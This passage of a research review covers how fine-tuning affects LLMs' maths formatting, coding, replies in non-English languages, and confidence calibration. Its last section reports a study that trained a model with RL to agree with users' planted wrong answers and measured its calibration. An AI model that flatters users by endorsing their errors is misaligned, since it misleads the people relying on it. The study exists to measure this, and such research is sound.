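Before training, the models already lost 15 points by giving correct answers in the wrong form. Soft-target training widened this gap between strict and flexible scores by 5.7 points, so format accounts for about a third of the 17.3-point fall in the strict score. The other two thirds remain under flexible extraction. With hard targets the gap narrowed slightly, so format does not seem to explain the loss. Under strict scoring, soft targets appear to do twice as much damage to mathematics as hard ones, but under flexible scoring the two differ by only about 2 points.

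The same soft-target training also damaged formatting outside mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models to write medical multiple-choice questions with four options and a marked answer. A program could read every question that GPT-OSS-20B wrote before training, but only 21% of those it wrote afterwards.

Oh and Gobet give only one GSM8K score for each model, so readers cannot divide the 25-point fall in the same way. Some of that fall could be due to format, since their models learned to produce one choice at a time.

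#### Fewer steps or worse arithmetic?

A lower score under flexible extraction still doesn't show that a model has become worse at arithmetic. It may calculate each step as well as before but write fewer steps. Baldelli and colleagues offer this as a plausible hypothesis for the losses they measured, since they trained on bare numbers and switched off written reasoning in models that normally use it. Testing it would mean checking whether the wrong solutions skip steps or miscalculate them.

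Some support comes from *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a new set of mathematics problems, using three versions of the answers:

- Bare answers without reasoning caused the largest falls on GSM8K, on 500 problems from MATH, and on the instruction-following test IFEval.
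- Answers with reasoning from an outside model, GPT-4o, caused smaller falls.
- Answers with reasoning generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning left the old scores close to where they started.

The order was the same when the new task was a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model can get worse at old mathematics problems by practicing new ones if the practice answers leave out the working. This result fits the shortened-reasoning explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bare answers were also the least like what the model would have written itself, and the researchers put more weight on this mismatch than on length.

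A model can get worse at mathematics even when it is trained on worked solutions. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH after training on synthetic mathematics data. About 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, which implies that about 2.6% went from wrong to right. The model therefore failed a fifth of the problems it had previously solved, although its average fell by only a seventh. The researchers attribute this to weaker recall of mathematical facts, but a count of changed answers cannot confirm that, because a missing step or a changed format would produce the same count.

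### Code

The evidence for code is weaker than for mathematics. None of the three experiments with one-word answers included a coding test, so it is unknown whether the same training would have damaged programming ability. The survey of legal and medical tuning included two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and its Gemma models got worse at both code and mathematics. Most other coding results come from models trained on mathematics, which is related to coding because both require working through exact steps in order.

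*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses. The researchers trained two small base models on all 395,000 examples in MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and GSM8K scores rose from about 25% to more than 60%. The next table shows how code and knowledge scores changed under full fine-tuning and rank-64 LoRA.

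| Model | Method | MBPP | Share of score lost | MMLU | Share lost above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Full | 28.4 → 16.8 | 41% | 49.6 → 45.6 | 16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | LoRA | 28.4 → 25.8 | 9% | 49.6 → 44.3 | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Full | 38.0 → 17.8 | 53% | 54.3 → 45.3 | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LoRA | 38.0 → 34.0 | 11% | 54.3 → 51.0 | 12% |

With full fine-tuning, code scores fell much further than knowledge scores, even after correction for guessing. Llama lost more than half of its MBPP score. But with LoRA, Llama lost about the same share of both, and Gemma lost more than twice as much knowledge as code. The data and starting models were identical, so which skill fell further depended on the fine-tuning method. This counts against explanations that treat code as inherently fragile.

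Other experiments found no loss in coding, or even a gain. *MathAgent* (2026) compares models trained on small sets of worked mathematics problems, including LIMO, which also showed modest losses in the survey of published models. The models' HumanEval scores rose, while their scores on the other general tests fell slightly. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models trained on mathematics stayed close to their starting score of 57.4% on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more thorough tests. Training on code can also harm mathematics. When the researchers then trained these models on 25,000 coding examples and updated all the weights, the score on the 500 MATH problems fell substantially, so they switched to LoRA.

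The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. MetaMathQA is hundreds of times larger than LIMO, and weights can drift further during a long run of full fine-tuning. The models differ too, and LIMO's long solutions may teach careful step-by-step work that also helps with programming. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

Small tests add to the uncertainty. In the FORM experiment, HumanEval fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, a difference of one problem out of 164. That model was also learning another programming language, so its stable score is weak evidence of how training in a new persona would affect its Python coding.

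Code can also fail for reasons that have little to do with programming skill. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the distance between two points. A fine-tuned model might write the correct formula but leave out the line that loads Python's mathematics library, so the program stops with an error. A model trained to be friendly might open with a cheerful sentence, which causes a syntax error if the test runs the whole reply as code. A third model might write a program that runs but forgets to take the square root, which is a real mistake in reasoning. HumanEval and MBPP count all three as failures. The Llama model's fall from 38.0% to 17.8% could include any mixture of them, and sorting the failed programs by error message would be a quick way to find out.

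## What happens to other languages after English-only training?

For users who write in languages such as Russian or Thai, the clearest loss from English-only fine-tuning is that the model starts replying in English. Its answers are often as accurate as before, and in some experiments more accurate. There is less evidence that English-only training makes models worse at understanding other languages or reasoning in them, partly because few tests measure these losses separately.

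A problem from MGSM illustrates three ways a model may do worse in other languages after English-only training. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. If a user asks this in Russian, the model may solve it correctly but reply in a language the user cannot read. It may misunderstand the question, miss the four eggs used for baking and answer $26. Or it may understand the question but make a reasoning mistake in Russian that it would not make in English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) includes a case of this last kind, in which a model got a problem wrong while reasoning in Ukrainian and solved it later in its training, after it had switched to English.

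A single score, such as the 29.4% fall in Llama's multilingual results after legal training, cannot show which of these happened. Scoring only the numerical answers doesn't reveal whether the model switched to English, and a program that identifies the language of a reply can detect only that switch. Failures of comprehension and reasoning are harder to tell apart, but a model that still gets a Russian question wrong when it reasons in English has probably misunderstood the question.

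### Replying in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this problem language confusion and introduced a benchmark for it in 15 languages. In one half of the benchmark, the user writes in a language such as Turkish and expects a reply in Turkish. In the other half, the user asks in English for a reply in Turkish. The main measure is the share of replies in which every line is in the expected language.

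The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Cohere's 35-billion-parameter model, Command R. Before fine-tuning, 85.3% of its replies were entirely in the language of the prompt. English-only SFT lowered the share to 77.8%, and English-only preference tuning then lowered it to 74.3%. When 10% of the SFT data was multilingual, most of it machine-translated, the share rose to 98.3%. The multilingual data did not reduce single stray words in the wrong language. Among replies with no wrong-language lines, 95.5% were free of such words, compared with 96.2% after English-only SFT.

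English-only training also made the base model better at following English prompts that asked for a reply in another language. The share of fully correct replies rose from 20.9% to 78.3%.

That experiment started from a base model, but Marchisio and colleagues also tested released chat models, and some had severe language confusion. On six Asian and Middle Eastern languages, the base version of Llama 3 70B kept to the user's language in 94.7% of replies and the chat version in only 12.1%. They attribute the drop to English-centered instruction tuning. The next release, Llama 3.1, scored 99.0% across all 15 languages, so developers can avoid the problem in a chat model.

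Chat models fine-tuned only on English can stop replying in the user's language. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes three finished chat models that were trained on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate nutritional content. On descriptions in other languages, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, even though the prompt told the models to use that language. This is probably because every training example was in English, so following the user's language and always using English produced the same output. The models still understood the non-English descriptions well enough to apply their new skill, since their average error on those meals fell from 85.6 to 59.6 (a figure that combines grams and kilocalories).

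In the same paper, models tuned on mathematics fell from 90.6% to 50.2% on MGSM. The score records only whether a reply uses the word for "answer" in the right language, so it is another measure of language confusion, not of mathematical ability.

A small change in probabilities may be enough to make a model switch languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that at 99.29% of the points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching, at least one of its three most probable tokens was in the right language. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suggest that SFT leaves models open to such errors because it never explicitly penalizes text in the wrong language. They added such a penalty using a method called ORPO, and their models kept to the right language even when settings made word choice more random.

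*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that after prolonged training in one language, bilingual models needed almost as much training to relearn their other language as a model that had never seen it.

### Mathematics in ten languages

*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) separates accuracy from language use more clearly than most studies. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on 1,000 English mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They then tested it on MGSM, using example solutions in each language to encourage the model to reason in that language. Besides mathematical accuracy and the share of replies in the right language, they measured the share of replies that met both conditions:

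$$A_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{reply } n \text{ is in the question's language}\}\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer } n \text{ is correct}\}$$

SFT raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 66.7%, but the share of replies in the question's language fell from 99.0% to 31.0%. Joint accuracy therefore fell from 58.1% to 21.9%. The table gives the results for each language as percentages, averaged over three training runs. The last column is for a model trained with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning (RL) described earlier.

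| Language | Correct before | Correct after SFT | In the right language after SFT | Both after SFT | In the right language after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.8 | 78.0 | 88.6 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
| German | 72.0 | 77.4 | 81.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 69.2 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 49.0 | 100.0 |
| Thai | 69.6 | 74.6 | 27.8 | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| Telugu | 29.6 | 35.2 | 22.8 | 5.8 | 100.0 |
| Bengali | 61.2 | 66.4 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 99.9 |
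| Japanese | 70.4 | 73.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| French | 62.4 | 79.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 99.9 |
| Russian | 65.6 | 83.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 100.0 |
| Swahili | 14.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |

Accuracy rose in all ten languages after fine-tuning, but the share of correct solutions written in Russian fell from 65.6% to 1.2%. The fine-tuned model is therefore better for a Russian speaker who only needs the final number, but much worse for one who wants to check the working in Russian.

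The table also allows a rough check on whether the model became worse at reasoning in each language. Dividing the "both" column by the share of replies in the right language gives the accuracy of the replies that didn't switch. In German that accuracy was 77%, up from 72% before training, and in Chinese it was 79%, up from 69%. In Bengali it was 41%, down from 61%. The model may have become worse at reasoning in Bengali, but only about 34 of the 250 Bengali replies in each run stayed in Bengali, and those may have been replies to unusually hard problems.

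After SFT, the model never replied to Swahili questions in Swahili, and it answered only 18.6% of them correctly. If it was reasoning in English, in which it solved 87.2% of GSM8K problems, the low score suggests a different weakness: it often didn't understand the questions. It had answered only 14.0% correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning didn't cause this weakness.

The researchers also tried SFT on machine translations of the same 1,000 problems and solutions in the ten languages. This kept 99.7% of MGSM replies in the right language, but average accuracy fell to 45.2%, well below its starting level. Telugu dropped from 29.6% to 8.8% and Bengali from 61.2% to 34.7%, while French rose from 62.4% to 69.3%. Poor translations may have caused some of these losses. The reported average and standard error also imply that, in one of three runs, the model stopped answering English questions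 in English after this training.

A small English dataset can change which language a model uses. The 1,000 mathematics examples that had this effect are close in number to the 1,617 conversations used to make models warmer. However, the mathematics examples contain long passages of English reasoning and teach the model a new way of writing out solutions, so short friendly replies might have a weaker effect.

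Comprehension may even decline less in another language than in English. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, eight models were trained on code, and their average score fell from 81.0% to 66.2% on questions about French passages and from 86.1% to 62.5% on questions about English passages. The two tests use different passages and French is a widely used language, so these results don't rule out greater losses in Bengali or Swahili.

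### When reinforcement learning changes the language

In *Learn Globally, Speak Locally*, RL barely affected language use except in Swahili. But it also barely affected mathematics, with accuracy on English GSM8K problems going from 81.2% to 80.4%. The researchers think the model received too few rewards to learn much. A method that leaves a model nearly unchanged will preserve its languages, so this is weak evidence that RL protects them.

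When RL does improve mathematics, it can make the model switch to English even if all the training problems are in another language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* used GRPO to train small chat models on translations of GSM8K, with a separate run for each language. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, not on the language of the reasoning. The next table shows the share of words in the training language before and after RL, and the change in accuracy on GSM8K in that language.

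| Training language | Llama 3.2 3B, words in the language | Accuracy, in points | Qwen2.5 1.5B, words in the language | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 95.5% → 94.1% | +7.4 | 92.3% → 92.9% | +1.3 |
| Japanese | 97.0% → 96.4% | +6.6 | 96.5% → 95.8% | +7.5 |
| Korean | 90.5% → 82.4% | +14.5 | 96.7% → 94.3% | +3.5 |
| Thai | 94.2% → 84.1% | +16.3 | 87.2% → 8.3% | +31.7 |
| Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | +17.1 | 98.8% → 99.3% | +4.9 |

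The switch to English follows from how GRPO works. A few of the model's sampled solutions may drift into English. If those are correct more often than the others, training makes English more likely in the next round, and the effect compounds. A third model, OLMo 2 1B, which was trained mainly on English, ended all five runs with less than 15% of its words in the language used for GRPO training.

Training on harder problems can cause the same change. The Qwen model still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 training steps on Korean GSM8K problems, but the share fell to 14.5% when harder problems were added. In Llama's Ukrainian run, an extra reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented most of the switch, but accuracy improved less.

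RL doesn't always have this effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned recent models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. The models already reasoned in English before fine-tuning, and none of 1,000 sampled reasoning traces was in Greek, even for Greek questions. After SFT on about 118,000 mostly Greek examples, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, with little change in accuracy. The researchers then applied RL to one of the models with a reward for correct answers, and 98.2% of its reasoning on Greek questions stayed in Greek. This may be because the model rarely produced English solutions to Greek questions after SFT, so RL had few to reward.

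### Forgetting in translation

Translation lets researchers test many language combinations after training on only a few. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained five models on sentence pairs that always included English. One dataset had 117,000 pairs covering Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, and the other had 54 million pairs covering Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. They then tested the models on languages missing from the data and on new combinations, such as German to Czech, of languages that had been paired only with English in training.

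Forgetting depended mainly on the size of the model relative to the amount of data. Larger models forgot less. When the researchers trained on samples of the larger dataset with 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair, forgetting went from minimal to severe as the samples grew. They give no threshold, but the ratio ranged from about 60,000 parameters per sentence pair, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the small dataset, to about three, for their smallest model trained on the large one.

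The format of the instructions also mattered. Some translation models use a special code to select the output language, whereas chat models follow a request in ordinary words. Liu and Niehues trained the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways and scored its translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality on which higher is better. For translation into languages missing from the training data, the average score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with ordinary instructions and fell to 60.9 with codes.

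Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the small dataset with ordinary instructions reduced the share of its translations in the requested language from 85.1% to 22.1% on new language combinations, and its COMET score from 63.8 to 57.2. Liu and Niehues explain that every training pair included English, so the model had learned to respond to German with English. When they wrote the training instructions in the target language, the model produced the right language 82.0% of the time and its COMET score rose to 70.9. Most of the apparent loss of translation skill therefore came from responding in the wrong language.

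Cross-lingual alignment also helped. This technique adds a term to the loss that makes the model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation more alike. In the smallest translation model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the COMET score on new combinations by 7.5 points, while fine-tuning with alignment raised it by more than 10. Alignment didn't prevent large declines when models that used language codes had to translate into a language missing from the training data.

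LoRA gave no clear advantage over full fine-tuning, causing about as much forgetting in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Liu and Niehues suggest this is because the model could already translate well and needed to change little, so the result may not apply to tasks further from what a model can already do.

Training on some languages can also improve a model's performance in others. The Llama model's average COMET score for translating from English into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian rose from 71.8 to 79.6, though none of these languages was in its training data. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) also reports slight gains in German translation after training on Amharic, Arabic or Spanish. The same training lowered average scores on general tests by 6 to 8 points, so a model can improve in other languages while losing other abilities.

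### Do low-resource languages lose first?

Some results fit the expectation that low-resource languages, those with little text in a model's original training data, degrade first. Swahili was the only language that the Qwen2.5-7B model noticeably switched away from after RL, and after SFT the model's replies contained no Swahili. In the two multilingual models trained with RL on translated problems, Chinese and Japanese held steady, while Thai and Ukrainian each collapsed in one of them.

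But the rule has too many exceptions to be reliable. After SFT on English mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B answered 5.8% of French questions in French and 2.6% of Russian questions in Russian. It answered Thai and Telugu questions in those languages several times as often, although far more text is available in French and Russian. The chat version of Llama 3 70B replied fully in the user's language to 31.0% of German prompts, 23.0% of Hindi prompts and 8.0% of Chinese prompts. Similarity to English doesn't explain the differences either, since French and Spanish are closely related and 88.6% of replies to Spanish questions were still in Spanish after SFT.

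The languages a model stops using also depend on the model. RL eliminated Ukrainian from the Llama model's reasoning but not the Qwen model's, and eliminated Thai only from the Qwen model's. The benefit of switching may matter more than the amount of text in a language, because RL reinforces English only when English solutions score better. This fits the Qwen model's gain of 31.7 points in Thai, but the Llama model gained 16.3 points while still reasoning mostly in Thai. A developer can't predict from a list of low-resource languages which ones a particular model will stop using.

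Accuracy in a language and use of that language in replies can also change separately. Low-resource languages often start with low accuracy, as Swahili did, so they have fewer points to lose. A model can keep or improve its accuracy in a high-resource language and still stop replying in it.

Small differences between languages may be noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model on the same Greek data three times, changing only the random seed, and got average scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A fall of a few points in one language after a single training run is therefore weak evidence of a loss. The fall in French from 99.9% or more to 5.8% of replies is far too large to dismiss as noise.

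## Does confidence still match accuracy?

Turning a base model into a chat model usually makes its confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right, even while its accuracy rises. Tests that measure only accuracy can't detect this. Much less is known about the effect of training a chat model further to change its tone or persona. In the most direct experiment, a model trained to agree with users' mistakes became slightly worse calibrated, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

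### Measuring the match

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

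Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The high-confidence bin is off by 15 points and the other bin is exact, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the confidence of every answer to 95% without changing which 69 are right. The ECE rises to $0.95 - 0.69 = 0.26$.

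A model that gave 69% confidence to all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows all three measures for the example, with ties counted as half in the AUROC.

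| | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Every answer at 95% | 69% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Every answer at 69% | 69% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Researchers also measure confidence in different ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can use token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model gives to each option's letter, rescaled to add up to 100%. They can also ask the model to state how sure it is, for example "90%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that either measure can be well calibrated while the other is not. Software that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer may use token probabilities, but people using a chat application see only the text, including hedges such as "I think". Fine-tuning a model to use a new tone could easily change those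 hedges without changing the token probabilities.

### How training pushes confidence too high

SFT keeps raising the model's confidence in answers it already gets right, because doing so still lowers the loss. Raising a right answer's probability from 70% to 99%, for example, lowers the loss from 0.36 to 0.01, although the model would have chosen that answer anyway. The higher confidence then carries over to new questions, including ones the model gets wrong.

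Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning finished chat models on questions they can already answer can make them overconfident. They sorted science questions from OpenBookQA by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then trained it on mixtures of known and unknown questions, keeping the total size the same. With known questions, the model's test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept climbing. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the AUROC was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones. The model trained on known questions averaged more than 85% confidence on both its right and wrong answers. Calibration worsened even when only a fifth of the training questions were known.

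A tone dataset consists largely of material the model can already handle. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, prompted GPT-4o to rewrite text without changing the facts. The same process could therefore make a warmer model overconfident. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues trained on questions with definite answers, whereas most of the tokens in a friendly reply are wording and explanation.

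Removing the known examples does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved for one science dataset and worsened for OpenBookQA. Penalizing high confidence only on examples the model had already mastered worked better, lowering Llama 3 8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Preference training can also inflate confidence. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that matched their preferences would give A 70% of the two answers' combined probability. But preference data usually records a single winner for each pair, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so training can push A's share toward 100%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this "preference collapse" spreads to multiple-choice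 questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

Xiao and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.20 on a mixture of general, medical and science questions. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores of all the options by one fitted number, lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.11. This correction makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which option ranks first, so much of the error was general overconfidence.

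A short round of LoRA fine-tuning on 3,000 questions and answers did better still, with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.07 and slightly higher accuracy. So more training on correct answers doesn't have to cause overconfidence, at least when the model starts out badly calibrated and the learning rate is very low.

### Base models and chat models compared

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of calibration across the whole training process. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B for three passes over instruction data, using either synthetic examples or conversations written by volunteers. Calibration generally worsened, and more so with longer training, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. The synthetic data harmed calibration more, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its repetitive content.

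With full fine-tuning, calibration visibly worsened from one pass to the next, but with LoRA it often changed by only about 0.001. RLHF added no significant harm, which seems to conflict with the preference-collapse explanation. However, Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF with LoRA after three passes of instruction tuning had already damaged the model's calibration, so it may have had little room to worsen further.

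Newer models show the same overall pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It tested each tuned model with a plain prompt and again in the chat format, which marks user and assistant turns. Its ECE uses the token probabilities of all four options, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures from Xiao and colleagues.

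| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

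Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average, and the chat format raised it by another 0.027. MMLU accuracy rose in all six models, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the worse calibration. The larger model in each family ended up better calibrated than the smaller one.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without any training. Comparing confidence before and after fine-tuning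 is also fair only if the prompt format stays the same.

#### Stated confidence can look better by accident

Instruction tuning can make a model's token probabilities less well calibrated while making its stated confidence better calibrated. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, each given from base to chat model.

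| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |

The chat model's average stated confidence was about 91% on every test, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Its ECE is almost exactly the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. It looks well calibrated on ARC-Easy mainly because the questions are easy, and the fall in ECE from 0.330 to 0.085 doesn't show that the model got better at judging its own answers.

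Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became worse calibrated in all six of their models. They asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that gives 90% confidence for nearly everything does far worse on this test than it would if asked only about its chosen answer.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence that chat models express to a small set of components that respond little to whether an answer is correct. Altering ten of them improved calibration considerably. If stated confidence depends on so few components, narrow training might change it without affecting the model's knowledge. The paper suggests post-training as a possible origin of this mechanism but doesn't test that.

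### Fine-tuning for a new task

It is hard to predict whether fine-tuning a model for a specific task will make its confidence match its accuracy better or worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 12 ways of computing confidence in six models fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics. Of the 216 combinations of score, dataset and model, 112 got worse after supervised fine-tuning and 104 got better. 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant.

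Those counts use a ranking measure instead of ECE. It records how well confidence orders answers from best to worst, so it can stay the same even if every confidence score becomes too high. The comparison with the original model is imperfect because some models weren't really attempting the task before SFT. When the researchers instead compared the final model with the model after one pass over the data, 110 combinations had got worse, but only two of the declines were significant. SFT tended to make scores based on token probabilities overconfident and scores based on agreement between repeated answers underconfident.

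Fine-tuning can leave a model very well calibrated on the task it was trained for. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict users' likes reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0056, with 75.8% accuracy. Fine-tuning can also lower confidence without improving accuracy. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that LoRA training on Arabic made already well-calibrated models spread probability more evenly across the options, while their accuracy barely changed.

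None of these results shows a side effect on a task outside the training. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for one by training a finished Qwen3 4B model on facts about 200 invented authors and then testing its stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training | TruthfulQA accuracy, in points | Brier score, in points (higher is worse) | MMLU accuracy, in points |
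|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | −13.9 | +14.7 | −19.6 |
| LoRA | −16.4 | +14.9 | −9.2 |
| SFT with smaller steps when the loss is high | −2.6 | +9.1 | −0.8 |

The Brier score rises both when a model makes more mistakes and when its confidence is misplaced, so the first two rows mix both kinds of damage. They are easier to tell apart in the last row, where accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and hardly at all on MMLU but the Brier score worsened by 9.1 points, which suggests that the model's calibration suffered much more than its knowledge.

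In the same experiment, every fact about an invented author was new to the model, yet the training still made its stated confidence on other questions less reliable. Developers therefore can't assume that training on unknown facts is safe, even though Wang and colleagues found it much safer than training on known ones when they tested multiple-choice science and mathematics questions.

LoRA halved the loss on MMLU but did not protect the Brier score, so the benefit Zhu and colleagues found isn't general. Results are also mixed for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model used to classify text. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that RoBERTa's ECE was 0.018 after full fine-tuning and about 0.15 after LoRA. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found LoRA better calibrated on some language tasks and full fine-tuning better on others. Both papers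 measured calibration on the trained task, so they are only indirect evidence about forgetting.

### Sycophancy, tone, persona and refusals

Few researchers have measured calibration before and after training for a narrow behavior, and developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

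The closest thing to a direct test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3 8B using reinforcement learning (GRPO). The reward was one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and minus one for contradicting it, plus up to half a point for confident wording. Sahoo trained a comparison model on correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions using supervised fine-tuning, then measured token probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions.

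| Model | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained on trivia | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained for sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The rise of 0.006 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$), so the paper's title overstates the result. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest change, but an increase like the average of 0.131 from instruction tuning would have been obvious. After Sahoo corrected each model's probabilities using 200 separate questions, the ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the trivia model and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo treats the difference of 0.005 between the sycophantic and trivia models as damage that the correction could not fully undo, but the difference is small, and the original model had a higher ECE than either.

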